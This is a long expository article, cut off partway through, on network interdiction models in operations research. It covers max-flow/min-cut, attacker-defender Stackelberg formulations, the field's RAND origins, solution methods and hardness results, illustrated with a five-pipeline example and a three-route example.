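# Network interdiction and attacker-defender models: the main formulations and what they assume about the attacker

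## What is a network interdiction problem?

Network interdiction is a branch of operations research that studies two opponents and a network, such as a railway, a power grid, or the roads that lead to a border. One side runs the network or travels across it. The other has a limited number of attacks, blockages or inspections and wants to put them where they do the most harm. Analysts at the RAND Corporation wrote the early studies with air strikes on supply lines in mind. Researchers have since used much the same mathematics to work out what a network's owner should protect.

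### Flows and cuts

A network consists of nodes, such as stations or junctions, and arcs, the links that join them. In the most common kind of model, each arc has a capacity, the most it can carry in a given time. Goods enter at a source and leave at a destination (many papers call it the "sink"), and the amount entering each node in between equals the amount leaving it. The maximum flow is the largest amount that can get from the source to the destination in that time without exceeding any arc's capacity.

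A network of five oil pipelines is enough to show most of what follows. Call it the pipeline example.

| Pipeline | Runs from | Runs to | Capacity (units a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | source | hub | 6 |
| A2 | source | hub | 2 |
| A3 | source | hub | 2 |
| B1 | hub | city | 5 |
| B2 | hub | city | 5 |

With nothing damaged, 10 units a day reach the city and all five pipelines run full.

A cut is a set of arcs whose removal leaves no route from the source to the destination. Its capacity is the sum of the capacities of its arcs. A1, A2 and A3 together form a cut with capacity 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. B1 and B2 also form a cut, with capacity 5 + 5 = 10. Any other cut in this network contains one of these two, so its capacity is at least 10.

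The smallest cut and the largest flow are both 10 because the two are equal in any network with one source and one destination, as Ford and Fulkerson (1954) proved in *Notes on Linear Programming*, a RAND memorandum. The easy half of the proof is that no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, since everything that travels from source to destination has to cross every cut.

The harder half is to show that some cut is as small as the largest flow. Ford and Fulkerson's proof in the journal version of *Maximal Flow Through a Network* starts with the arcs that are full in every maximum flow. Suppose some route avoided all of these arcs. Then each arc on that route would have spare room in at least one maximum flow. The average of those flows is also a maximum flow, and it would have room on every arc of the route, so more could go through, which is a contradiction. The always-full arcs therefore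 block every route, but they may block a route more than once. In the pipeline example, all five pipelines are always full, and their capacities add up to 20. So the proof keeps only the always-full arcs that goods can reach from the source without first crossing another, which in the example are A1, A2 and A3. Every unit of flow crosses this smaller set exactly once, so the set's capacity equals the flow.

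The theorem assumes one source and one destination, or at least that any source may supply any destination. Ford and Fulkerson gave a small counterexample in which each source may ship only to its own destination. The smallest cut has capacity 4, but the largest flow is 3.

An interdictor can use the theorem to find a network's bottlenecks, but it isn't enough for choosing targets, because the interdictor may lack the means to sever a whole cut, and the resources needed to strike a target need not increase with its capacity. Both cuts in the pipeline example have capacity 10, but one takes three strikes to sever and the other takes two.

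### The attack and the reply

The interdictor is the player who removes, blocks or slows parts of the network. The operator is the player who runs it and reroutes the flow after an attack. The basic problem, as *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) puts it, is to find a given number of arcs whose removal leaves the smallest maximum flow. In symbols:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{y \in Y(x)} \; v(y)$$

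Here $x$ is a list of strikes, and $X$ contains every list the interdictor has the resources to carry out. $Y(x)$ contains the flows still possible after the strikes, and $v(y)$ is the amount that a flow $y$ delivers. The operator's maximisation problem is inside the interdictor's minimisation problem. An optimisation problem that contains a second player's optimisation problem is called a bilevel program.

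The inner problem matters because ignoring the operator's response can overstate the damage from an attack. In the pipeline example, a successful strike destroys one pipeline, and the operator then reroutes oil through whatever is left. Suppose that before the attack A1 sends 5 units into B1 and 1 unit into B2, while A2 and A3 each send 2 units into B2. The interdictor destroys A2 and B1. Without rerouting, only 3 units still get through, 1 from A1 and 2 from A3, so the loss is 7 units. But B2 now has spare capacity, and A1 has oil it can no longer send into B1. The operator can therefore send 2 more units from A1 into B2, which fills B2 to its capacity of 5 and reduces the loss to 5 units.

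Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader moves first, and a follower sees the move and responds. Here the interdictor leads and the operator follows. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) give three conditions that make this form appropriate for modeling terrorist attacks. The two sides must move one after the other. The attacker must also have a perfect model of how the operator will run the system, even after the attack, and must use that model to best advantage.

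The first of these conditions matters because the attack on A2 and B1 would leave 3 units instead of 5 if the operator had to fix the routes in advance and could not change them afterward. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) contrasts the Stackelberg tradition, in which one player moves first, with simultaneous games. In one such game, by Washburn and Wood, a traveller picks a path and the interdictor picks one arc to inspect, each without seeing the other's choice.

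### From planning strikes to planning defences

The study of network interdiction grew out of a Cold War question about railways. In October 1955 T. E. Harris of RAND and F. S. Ross, a retired general who had headed the US Army's Transportation Corps in Europe, finished *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, a secret report for the US Air Force. They used "interdiction" to mean the interruption of railway movement by air power. Specialists at the time mostly treated a railway network as a bundle of separate through lines. Harris and Ross (1955) objected that an air force could cut all of those lines and traffic might still move by other routes.

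Harris and Ross therefore modelled the system as a network whose nodes were operating divisions, the districts into which railways organise themselves, rather than stations or junctions. The capacity of an arc was the total that two neighbouring divisions could pass to each other in a day. In *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, Schrijver (2012) counts 44 nodes and 105 links in their model of the western Soviet Union and eastern Europe. The Pentagon had declassified their report in 1999 at his request. Harris and Ross found a flow of 163,000 tons a day and a cut with the same capacity, which they labelled "the bottleneck". They had used a quick hand procedure, known as flooding, that doesn't guarantee a maximum flow, but when a flow equals the capacity of a cut, the flow is maximum and the cut is minimum.

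Harris had also put the flow problem to Ford and Fulkerson, who credit him in their paper and describe the task as finding the largest flow between two cities. Schrijver argues that Harris and Ross wanted the smallest cut because their aim was to interdict the railway. That seems right about the motive, though their stated purpose was to give a commander quick estimates of what each of several plans of attack would achieve. One of their worked cases puts some railway divisions out of action and finds that about 103,000 tons a day could still move. They changed the origins for that case, so the drop from 163,000 isn't all due to damage. The method calculates the flow that remains after damage specified by the planner, but it doesn't find the best attack that a limited force could make.

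Harris and Ross were also less sure of their capacity estimates than most later modelers have been. They describe two towns connected by a direct line and a detour that together carry 40 trains a day. If the direct line is cut, the estimates suggest that 10 trains a day will get through. Harris and Ross thought that 15 to 18 might, because the terminals at both ends could handle far more trains than the detour normally brought them. Most later models, including the pipeline example, assume that the surviving arcs keep the same capacity after an attack.

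Richard Wollmer, also at RAND, studied how to choose an attack rather than how to evaluate one. *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network* (Wollmer, 1963) gave procedures for finding the single most damaging link to attack. If the enemy has unlimited trains, the best target is the link whose loss most reduces the number of trains the network can take, but if the enemy has few trains, it is the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes. *Removing Arcs from a Network* (Wollmer, 1964) extended the unlimited-trains problem to the removal of any given number of arcs, or links. It presented the problem as a way to see how sensitive a transport system is to closing roads for repairs, but the mathematics is the same when roads are closed by bombing.

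The next papers made the interdictor's means more realistic. Mustin (1967), in *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network*, considered a planner with a limited number of sorties who must decide which targets to hit and how many sorties to send against each. McMasters and Mustin (1970), in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*, gave the interdictor a total budget. In their model an attack can remove part of an arc's capacity, using up the budget in proportion to the amount removed. Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, returned to removing whole arcs. Their interdictor is a field commander who faces an enemy on several battlefields and wants to cut off supplies to all of them. They searched for the best attack by branch and bound, which splits the possible attacks into groups and discards any group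 that can't contain the best one. In 1993 Kevin Wood wrote the problem as an integer program, and much later work builds on that form.

In the 2000s, planners began using interdiction models from the defender's side. In *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) cast terrorists as the interdictor and "us" as the defender. They call this an attacker-defender model, in which the attacker strikes first and the operator then makes the best use of what is left. The solution is a list of the components whose joint loss would do the most damage, which is a natural place to start when deciding what to harden, meaning to protect so that attacks on it fail. One example is a simplified crude-oil network in which attackers can hit pipeline segments but not pumping stations and, according to intelligence reports, can form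 at most a certain number of squads. The example has the same structure as the interdiction model, except that Brown and colleagues measure damage in money, with a penalty for each barrel of unmet demand.

### Who the attacker is

In another line of models, the interdictor is on the side of the law, so "interdictor" and "attacker" are not synonyms, although the infrastructure papers make them sound that way. This line starts from a weakness that RAND noticed in the flow models during the 1960s. Wollmer (1968), in *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks*, pointed out that infiltrators and guerrillas need so few supplies that no amount of bombing could push a network's capacity below what they require. He therefore left capacity out of his model. Instead, an infiltrator tries to get from one node to another, and the interdictor places forces on arcs or nodes to stop him. The infiltrator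 picks the path with the best chance of getting through, and the interdictor tries to make that chance as small as possible.

A player who crosses a network while trying to avoid delay or detection is called an evader. The best-known evaders in the later literature are nuclear smugglers. In *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, Nehme (2009) models an interdictor with limited resources who installs radiation detectors at border checkpoints to minimise the probability that a smuggler crosses undetected. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Improving detection of nuclear smuggling goal of computer model of mechanical engineers* (2007), Los Alamos National Laboratory had used a model by David Morton and Feng Pan for four years to help decide where to place detectors in Russia.

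In smuggling models, the hostile party is the evader and the interdictor is the border police. Flow models can assign the roles the same way. Cormican (1995) uses a single maximum-flow model both for air attacks on an enemy's supply lines and for reducing imports of illegal drugs, and in the drug case the traffickers run the network. *k-Submodular Interdiction Problems under Distributional Risk-Receptiveness and Robustness* (2024) calls the interdictor the "attacker" and the player who moves drugs or nuclear material the "defender". Brown and colleagues admit that "defender" is a misnomer even in their own two-stage models, where nobody defends anything and "system operator" would be more accurate. The least confusing option is to use "attacker" only for the hostile party, which is the interdictor in infrastructure models and the evader in smuggling models.

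What a Stackelberg model assumes the attacker knows depends on whether the attacker moves first or second. An attacker who strikes a pipeline network moves first, so the model assumes the attacker can predict how the operator will reroute. A smuggler moves second, after the police have placed their detectors, so the model assumes the smuggler knows where the detectors are.

### What every model assumes about the attacker

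Smith and Song (2020), in *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms*, pass from the founding work to models with incomplete information, unequal information, chance, and play over several rounds. Each of those variations changes something that the older models had settled, often without comment. Anyone who builds an interdiction model has to take a position on six matters:

- Order of moves: one side has to commit first unless both choose at once, and in the pipeline example the attacker strikes before the operator reroutes.
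- Budget: the attacker can make only so many strikes or spend only so much, and the modeller has to put a number on it.
- Chance of success: a strike may always destroy its target or, as Cormican, Morton and Wood (1998), in *Stochastic Network Interdiction*, allow, may succeed only some of the time.
- Sight of the defences: the attacker may see exactly where the protection is, may see nothing, or may know only the odds, like Wollmer's infiltrator, who knows how likely a force is to be at each place but not where it is today.
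- Knowledge of the network: the attacker may have the true picture of routes and capacities or a mistaken one, and in *Securing a border under asymmetric information* (2014) the police and the smuggler perceive the same system differently.
- Aims and skill: the attacker may want exactly the damage that the model measures and find the best way to cause it, or may want something else, or may plan badly.

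In its simplest form, the pipeline example gives the attacker a fixed budget of strikes and assumes that every strike succeeds, that the attacker knows every capacity, and that the only aim is to leave the city with as little oil as possible. Brown and colleagues defend such assumptions as prudent because the operator does no worse than predicted if the real attacker has a poorer model of the system or bungles the plan. This holds as long as the assumed budget is at least as large as the real one. They concede that the defender may be guessing the budget, so they advise solving the model for a range of budgets. Their argument is about how much damage to expect, and it leaves open whether the pipeline to protect against a perfect attacker is also the one to protect against a weaker or less informed attacker.

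## How is the most damaging attack on a flow network found?

An analyst has to know what a perfect attacker would do before comparing a defence against that attacker with a defence against a weaker one. In the pipeline example, the analyst can work this out by hand, because there are only five ways to destroy one pipeline and ten ways to destroy two, and calculating the flow after each attack takes seconds. A road network with 10,000 arcs has about 50 million possible pairs of targets and about 167 billion triples, so trying every attack soon becomes impractical as the number of targets grows.

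The problem is easy to solve at any size when the interdictor wants to stop the flow completely at the lowest cost. The solution is the smallest cut when each arc's capacity is replaced with the cost of destroying that arc. In the pipeline example, where every strike costs the same, the cheapest cut is B1 and B2, at two strikes. If the interdictor's budget covers the cheapest cut, that cut is an optimal attack, because it reduces the flow to zero.

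Smaller budgets make the problem harder. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2015) point out in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction* that the best attack may then be unrelated to the cheapest cut. In the pipeline example, the best single strike is on A1, which leaves 4 units a day, whereas a strike on B1 or B2 leaves 5. A planner could also look for the cheapest attack that reduces the flow to a chosen level, which Bentoumi, Furini and colleagues call the "blocker problem". It is no easier, because a method for either problem also solves the other.

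### Turning two problems into one

Wood (1993), in *Deterministic network interdiction*, puts the min-max problem from the previous section in terms of individual arcs. Let $u_k$ be the capacity of arc $k$ and $r_k$ the amount of resource it takes to destroy the arc, such as a number of air sorties. The interdictor has $R$ units of resource in total. Set $x_k = 1$ if the interdictor strikes arc $k$ and $x_k = 0$ otherwise. If $y_k$ is the flow on arc $k$ and $v$ the total that reaches the destination, the problem is

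$$\min_{x}\;\max_{y}\; v \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le y_k\le u_k(1-x_k),\qquad \sum_k r_k x_k\le R.$$

The expression $u_k(1-x_k)$ is the arc's capacity after the attack, which is $u_k$ if the interdictor leaves the arc alone and zero if not.

Standard optimisation software can't take the problem in this form, because one player minimises while the other maximises. Steinrauf in 1991 and Wood in 1993 showed how to rewrite it as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, give a compact version of the derivation. They begin by restoring every arc to full capacity and charging the operator a penalty of 1 for each unit sent along a struck arc:

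$$\min_{x}\;\max_{y}\; \Big(v-\sum_k x_k y_k\Big) \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le y_k\le u_k.$$

This change doesn't affect the answer. The operator earns 1 for each unit of oil delivered but loses at least 1 if the unit's route includes a struck arc, so it gains nothing by using such a route. If the interdictor strikes A1, for example, the operator can still send 10 units, but the 6 that pass through A1 earn nothing after the penalty, so the total is 4.

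Once the strikes are fixed, the operator's problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and its limits are all sums of unknowns multiplied by constants. A linear program has a dual, which is a second linear program built from the same numbers. If the original maximises, the dual minimises, and the two reach the same best value. For maximum flow, the dual is the minimum-cut problem. Royset and Wood replace the operator's maximisation with its dual. Both players' problems are now minimisations, so they merge into one:

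$$\min_{x,\alpha,\theta}\;\sum_k u_k\theta_k$$

$$\text{with}\quad \alpha_i-\alpha_j+\theta_k+x_k\ge 0\ \text{ for each arc } k \text{ from } i \text{ to } j,\qquad \sum_k r_k x_k\le R.$$

Every variable is 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is 0 at the source and 1 at the destination. The penalty keeps the merged program linear. Without it, the dual would contain $x_k\theta_k$, a product of two unknowns.

In the resulting problem, the interdictor chooses a cut. Each node gets a label $\alpha$, which is 0 on the source's side of the cut and 1 on the destination's side. For an arc that runs from a 0 to a 1, the difference $\alpha_i-\alpha_j$ is −1, so either $x_k$ is 1 and the interdictor strikes the arc, or $\theta_k$ is 1 and the arc's full capacity is added to the surviving flow. For all other arcs, both variables can be 0.

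In the pipeline example, only the hub's label is undecided. If the hub is labeled 1, the arcs that cross from 0 to 1 are A1, A2 and A3. If it is labeled 0, they are B1 and B2.

### One cut at a time

The same result lets a person search by hand. For each cut, they spend the budget on the arcs whose loss removes the most capacity, and then they pick the cut with the least capacity left. Royset and Wood prove that this always finds the most damaging attack.

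| Number of strikes | Best attack on A1, A2 and A3 | Best attack on B1 and B2 | Smallest flow left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, leaves 10 | none, leaves 10 | 10 |
| 1 | A1, leaves 4 | B1 or B2, leaves 5 | 4 |
| 2 | A1 with A2 or A3, leaves 2 | B1 and B2, leaves 0 | 0 |

Chestnut and Zenklusen credit Cynthia Phillips, who studied the problem in 1993 under the name "network inhibition", with observing that some best attack always lies inside a single cut. After any attack, the network that remains has a smallest cut. Strikes on arcs outside that cut don't reduce its capacity, so the interdictor could skip them and still hold the flow down to the same level. For example, the attack on A2 and B1 from the previous section leaves 5 units, but so does a strike on B1 alone.

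When some arcs take more resources to destroy than others, choosing the best ones to strike within a cut is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. An arc's value is the capacity removed by destroying it, and its weight is the resources the strike requires. Starting with the arcs that give the most damage per unit of resources doesn't always produce the best attack. Suppose that A1 takes four sorties to destroy, that A2 and A3 take one each, and that the interdictor has four sorties for this cut. A2 and A3 offer 2 units of damage per sortie, against 1.5 for A1, but striking them leaves two sorties that can't destroy anything, and 6 units get through. Using all four sorties on A1 lets only 4 units through. Military planners can usually solve knapsack problems like these easily because the resource requirements are small whole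 numbers.

The best single strike and the best pair of strikes in the table have no target in common, so no ranked list of the "most vital" pipelines can be right for both budgets. Ranked by the damage each loss would do on its own, A1 comes first with 6 units, and B1 and B2 tie for second with 5. Destroying the top two, say A1 and B1, leaves 4 units, the same as destroying A1 alone. Choosing targets one after another doesn't work either. After A1, the best second target is A2 or A3, and 2 units still get through, although two strikes could have stopped everything.

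Rankings fail because the damage from a strike depends on the other strikes. Destroying B1 cuts the flow to the city by 5 units if the rest of the network is intact, but does nothing if A1 has already been destroyed. Earlier strikes can also increase the damage from a later one. Once A1 is gone, destroying B2 does no further damage, but if B1 is also gone, destroying B2 stops the last 4 units. In *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026) give conditions, some of which depend only on where attacks can fall, under which the extra damage from a strike never shrinks as other strikes are added, and conditions under which it never grows. The five-pipeline network satisfies neither set. For networks that satisfy one of them, they use the pattern to add constraints that rule out many attacks at once, and the solver finishes about ten times faster.

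### Putting a price on strikes

The number of cuts is the main obstacle to the hand method. Each node between the source and the destination can go on either side, so every extra node doubles the number of ways to divide the network. Royset and Wood avoid most of this work with a technique called Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces a hard limit with a price. (They credit its use on this problem to a 1997 thesis by Derbes.)

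Suppose the interdictor can use unlimited resource, but each unit adds a penalty of $\lambda$ units of flow. For each arc in a cut, the interdictor can either leave the arc's capacity $u_k$ in place or destroy the arc for a penalty of $\lambda r_k$, where $r_k$ is the resource needed. The better choice adds $\min(u_k,\lambda r_k)$ to the total the interdictor wants to minimize. The best attack for a given $\lambda$ therefore comes from an ordinary minimum cut in a network where each arc has capacity $\min(u_k,\lambda r_k)$, and computers find minimum cuts very quickly.

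In the pipeline example, suppose a strike costs 5. The cut through A1, A2 and A3 then costs 5 + 2 + 2 = 9, because only A1 is worth destroying, and the cut through B1 and B2 costs 5 + 5 = 10. The first cut costs less, so the interdictor strikes only A1. If the price of a strike falls to 3, the cuts cost 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and 3 + 3 = 6, so the interdictor strikes B1 and B2. Two prices are enough to find the best attack with one strike and the best attack with two.

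The method also proves that these attacks are the best. The total cost at any price, minus the value of the whole budget at that price, $\lambda R$, is a lower bound on the flow left by any attack within the budget. With a budget of one strike and a price of 5, the bound is 9 − 5 = 4, which is the flow that the strike on A1 leaves.

Prices don't always give a tight lower bound. Suppose that A1, A2 and A3 are invulnerable and that B1 and B2 can carry 8 units each. One strike then leaves 8 units and two strikes leave none. The interdictor buys two strikes if each costs less than 5 and none if each costs more than 5. No price makes a single strike the best buy. For a budget of one strike, the highest lower bound that prices give is 5, but the true answer is 8.

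Royset and Wood fill such gaps by searching through cuts. For each cut, they use the price to calculate a quick lower bound on the flow that would remain after an attack on that cut within the budget. If the bound is no better than the best attack found so far, they discard the cut. Otherwise, they solve the cut's knapsack problem. They accept an attack once they show that it is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible, usually 1% or 5%.

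They wanted this because a commander who doesn't know how many sorties will be available needs the best attack for every budget, and a hastily organised headquarters may not have a licence for commercial optimisation software. So they compared their program with a version that used CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, for the difficult budgets. Each test ran on a laptop and covered every budget from zero to the amount that stops all flow.

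On three kinds of artificial grid, the new method was on average 24, 42 and 119 times faster. The largest grid had 3,200 nodes apart from the source and the destination. With the most varied costs and a 1% tolerance, the new method took 28 seconds on it, while the version with CPLEX took nearly 38 minutes. Royset and Wood also used the road map of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., with capacities that they drew at random or based on speed limits. On this map, the new method was on average 30 times faster for one set of sources and destinations and 15 times faster for another.

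The gains were uneven, though. In one road problem, the new method took 8.5 seconds and the version with CPLEX took 14.2. The gain was small because the bounds from prices were weak and the program had to examine many cuts. Allowing a 5% tolerance cut the new method's time to 0.7 seconds. The comparison used a 2005 version of CPLEX, so the ratios are weak evidence of how the method compares with today's solvers. The more lasting result is that planners could solve networks with thousands of nodes on an ordinary laptop almost twenty years ago.

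### How hard the problem is

These results are for particular networks, and no known method is fast on every network. Computer scientists call a method fast, or "polynomial-time", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is fast, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Wood proved in 1993 that deciding whether an attack within a given budget can reduce the flow to a given level is NP-complete, even when every arc costs the same to strike. The problem is "strongly" NP-complete, meaning it stays hard even when all the capacities and costs are small numbers.

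Wood's proof uses the clique problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a group of people contains $k$ who are all friends with one another. Chestnut and Zenklusen use a similar construction that shows where the difficulty comes from. Their network has one node for each person and one for each friendship. The source sends 1 unit to each person's node through an arc that the attacker cannot strike. That node can send the unit on to any friendship the person belongs to, and each friendship node can send any amount to the destination. The attacker can remove any other arc with one strike.

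To cut off a set of people, the interdictor must strike once at every friendship that involves any of them. Each person who remains connected lets 1 unit through, and the interdictor can spare only the friendships among those remaining people. Suppose the interdictor's budget equals the total number of friendships minus $k(k-1)/2$, the number of friendships in a group of $k$ people who all know one another. The flow can fall to $k$ only if some $k$ people form such a group, called a clique, so a fast method for finding the best attack would also find cliques.

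Phillips gave a separate hardness proof in the same year. It starts from the problem of splitting a network into two equal halves while cutting as few arcs as possible.

The difficulty depends on how many strikes the interdictor can make. Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, notes that for any fixed number of strikes, trying every combination takes polynomial time. This can still be slow in practice, since three strikes on 10,000 arcs allow about 167 billion combinations. By contrast, Matuschke proves that the problem is NP-hard for just two strikes when the interdictor randomizes its choice of targets.

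A planar network can be drawn on paper without any arcs crossing, as the pipeline example can. On such a drawing, a cut between one source and one destination corresponds to a closed loop around one of them that crosses only the arcs of the cut. Phillips used this to turn the search for the best cut into a search for the best loop. *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs* (Zenklusen, 2008) explains the method and extends it to networks whose arcs have directions. The method's running time depends on the size of both the network and the numbers in the problem, so it is practical when those numbers are modest.

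On planar networks the problem is still NP-complete, but only weakly, meaning that the difficulty comes from large numbers in the input. Even choosing what to attack in a single cut is a knapsack problem, which is weakly NP-complete. Phillips's approach also gives approximate answers as close to the best as the planner likes, in time that grows reasonably with the required accuracy. Kann (2000) lists this result for attacks that can remove part of an arc's capacity.

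These results assume one source and one destination. In an ordinary flow problem, several sources can be reduced to one by adding an artificial source that feeds them all, but the extra arcs may have to cross others, so the network may no longer be planar. Zenklusen wrote in 2008 that nobody knew whether the interdiction problem on planar networks with several sources and destinations was strongly NP-complete.

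#### Settling for a good attack

In 2003, Burch and colleagues published the first fast method with a guarantee for general networks. The planner chooses a number $\varepsilon$, and the method returns either an attack within the budget that leaves at most $1+1/\varepsilon$ times the smallest flow achievable within the budget, or an attack that leaves no more than that smallest flow but may use up to $1+\varepsilon$ times the budget. The planner can't choose which of the two the method returns. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attack either stays within the budget and leaves at most twice the minimum flow, or leaves no more than the minimum but may use up to twice the budget.

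The example in which one strike was never the best buy helps to explain this. The method solves a simplified problem that allows fractions of a strike, then expresses its solution as an average of two real attacks. Here these are no strikes, which leaves 10 units, and two strikes, which leave none. Their average uses exactly one strike and leaves 5 units. But an interdictor can't carry out an average, so it has to choose between an attack that stays within the budget and one that exceeds it.

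Chestnut and Zenklusen gave the first method with a guarantee for arbitrary costs that never exceeds the budget. In a network with $n$ nodes, it leaves at most $2(n-1)$ times the smallest possible flow. The method is easiest to describe when all strikes cost the same. On the best cut, the interdictor hits the arcs with the largest capacities, so some threshold separates the arcs it strikes from those it spares. The method tries every threshold, each time dividing the network's arcs into large and small ones. It looks for a cut with few enough large arcs to destroy within the budget and little total capacity in its small arcs. To limit the small-arc capacity, it merges any two nodes that can be separated only by cutting through a lot of it, then finds the cut with the fewest large arcs.

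At most $n-1$ other cuts together contain all the small arcs that survive in this cut, and the small arcs in each of those cuts carry no more than the best attack would leave, which gives the factor of $n-1$. The extra factor of 2 appears when costs differ, because the method then solves the knapsack problem only approximately.

The guarantee is weak for networks of realistic size. With 3,672 nodes, as in Royset and Wood's road problems, it only ensures that the remaining flow is at most 7,342 times the minimum. When all strikes cost the same, Boeckmann and Thielen (2024), in *A (B+1)-approximation for network flow interdiction with unit costs*, give a better guarantee that depends on the number of strikes, $B$, instead of the network's size. Their method leaves at most $B+1$ times the smallest possible flow, or three times with two strikes. Boeckmann (2023), in *Algorithms for Municipal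 Flood Mitigation, Related Interdiction Problems, and Knapsack Problems*, describes this as the first guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's size, but *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* had already stated one of the same form in 2013.

All these guarantees concern the flow that remains after an attack. A planner may care more about the flow that an attack removes, but no comparable guarantee is possible for that amount unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. Chestnut and Zenklusen show that it is NP-hard even to decide whether an attack within the budget can reduce the flow at all. A construction in Zenklusen's earlier paper makes this plausible. It adds an indestructible arc of capacity $K$ in front of the source of any network, where $K$ is no more than the network can carry. The new network carries exactly $K$ units before the attack. An attack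 reduces that amount only if it pushes the flow in the original network below $K$, so deciding whether any damage is possible is as hard as the full problem.

Whether a fast method could come much closer to the best attack than $2(n-1)$ depends, in Chestnut and Zenklusen's analysis, on Densest $k$-Subgraph, the problem of finding the $k$ people in a group who have the most friendships among themselves. They use the friendship network again. If an interdiction method leaves at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible flow, it finds at most $\alpha k$ people who have at least as many friendships among themselves as the best group of $k$. Choosing $k$ of these people at random keeps roughly one in $\alpha^2$ of the friendships, so a good method for interdiction would give a fairly good method for Densest $k$-Subgraph.

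The journal version, *Hardness and approximation for network flow interdiction* (2017), shows that a guarantee of $n^{\varepsilon}$ for interdiction would imply one of $2n^{4\varepsilon}$ for Densest $k$-Subgraph. After almost two decades of work, the best guarantee for that problem in 2015 was about $n^{1/4}$. Under assumptions that many computer scientists accept, no fast method gets arbitrarily close to the best answer for Densest $k$-Subgraph, so none does for interdiction either.

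Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026), in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, overstate this result when they summarise it as hardness of approximation within a factor of $n^{\varepsilon}$ for any positive $\varepsilon$. That can't be true for $\varepsilon = 2$, because a fast method achieves a factor of $2(n-1)$, which is smaller than $n^2$. The proven limits leave a wide gap between an arbitrarily close approximation and one that is off by a factor of $n-1$. *Interdicting Structured Combinatorial Optimization Problems with {0,1}-Objectives* (2015) describes similar gaps for the interdiction of shortest paths and matchings.

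A planner may still be able to find a near-best attack on a particular network, because the hardness proofs rely on networks built to be difficult. Royset and Wood's program got within 1% of the best attack on every network they tried, but there is no guarantee that it will do so on other networks.

### Partial damage and attacks on nodes

So far the interdictor has had to destroy an arc completely or leave it alone. If the interdictor can instead remove part of an arc's capacity, as in McMasters and Mustin's model, and each unit of capacity costs the same to remove, the problem becomes trivial. *On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks* (2019) shows that the interdictor spends the budget $B$ on the arcs of a minimum cut with capacity $C$, which leaves a flow of $C-B$, or zero if the budget is larger than the cut. In the pipeline example, a budget of 4 units leaves a flow of 6,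 whether the interdictor spends it on the pipelines into the hub or on those out of it.

The choice of cut matters again when the cost per unit varies. Suppose a whole strike still destroys any one pipeline, but the interdictor can also use part of a strike to remove the same share of a pipeline's capacity. With one and a quarter strikes, the best attack destroys A1 and a quarter of A2, which leaves 3.5 units. With one and a half, it destroys B1 and half of B2, which leaves 2.5. The knapsack problem is now easy, because the interdictor can take the arcs in order of damage per unit of cost and split the last one, but finding the right cut is still NP-hard in general. Caps on the damage to each arc also make the problem difficult again. Wirschem, Bochkarev and Ruzika show in *Bi-Objective Approach to Parametric Max-Flow Interdiction*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, that with such caps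 the rate at which extra budget reduces the flow can change exponentially many times, even if every unit of capacity costs the same to remove.

An interdictor may also be able to attack nodes, and destroying a node also removes all its arcs. In the pipeline example, one strike on the hub stops all 10 units, while the best single strike on a pipeline still lets 4 through. Gupta and colleagues use node attacks to represent checkpoints on drug routes. The standard way to model node attacks is to split each node that can be attacked in two. Incoming arcs lead to the first half, outgoing arcs leave from the second, and a new arc joins the halves. Striking the new arc has the same effect as destroying the node, so the integer program needs no other change. On planar networks, the split can force arcs to cross, and Zenklusen devised a different transformation that avoids this.

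## How are attacks that add delay or risk modelled?

An attack may slow a network's users without stopping them. A checkpoint or a damaged bridge slows traffic on one road, and drivers who know about it look for a quicker route. In shortest-path interdiction, the interdictor chooses which arcs to slow, and a single traveller then takes the quickest route. The interdictor tries to make that route as slow as possible.

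In an example called the route example here, three separate roads connect two towns and take 10, 12 and 15 hours to travel. The interdictor has one checkpoint, which adds 4 hours to the road where it is placed.

| Checkpoint on | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | The traveller needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no route | 10 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Route 1 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Route 2 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 10 |
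| Route 3 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 10 |

The best place for the checkpoint is Route 1, and the traveller then switches to Route 2 and arrives in 12 hours. The checkpoint adds 4 hours to Route 1 but delays the traveller by only 2, because Route 2 is normally 2 hours longer. A checkpoint that added 40 hours would cause the same delay. This assumes that the traveller knows where the checkpoint is. A traveller who didn't know would drive into it and need 14 hours. A later section covers this case.

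### One program for both players

Let $c_k$ be the time it takes to cross arc $k$ and $d_k$ the delay that an attack adds. As before, $x_k$ is 1 if the interdictor attacks the arc and 0 if not, $r_k$ is the resource the attack takes, and $R$ is the budget. If $y_k$ is 1 for each arc on the traveller's route and 0 elsewhere, the problem is

$$\max_{x}\;\min_{y}\;\sum_k (c_k+d_kx_k)\,y_k \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k r_kx_k\le R.$$

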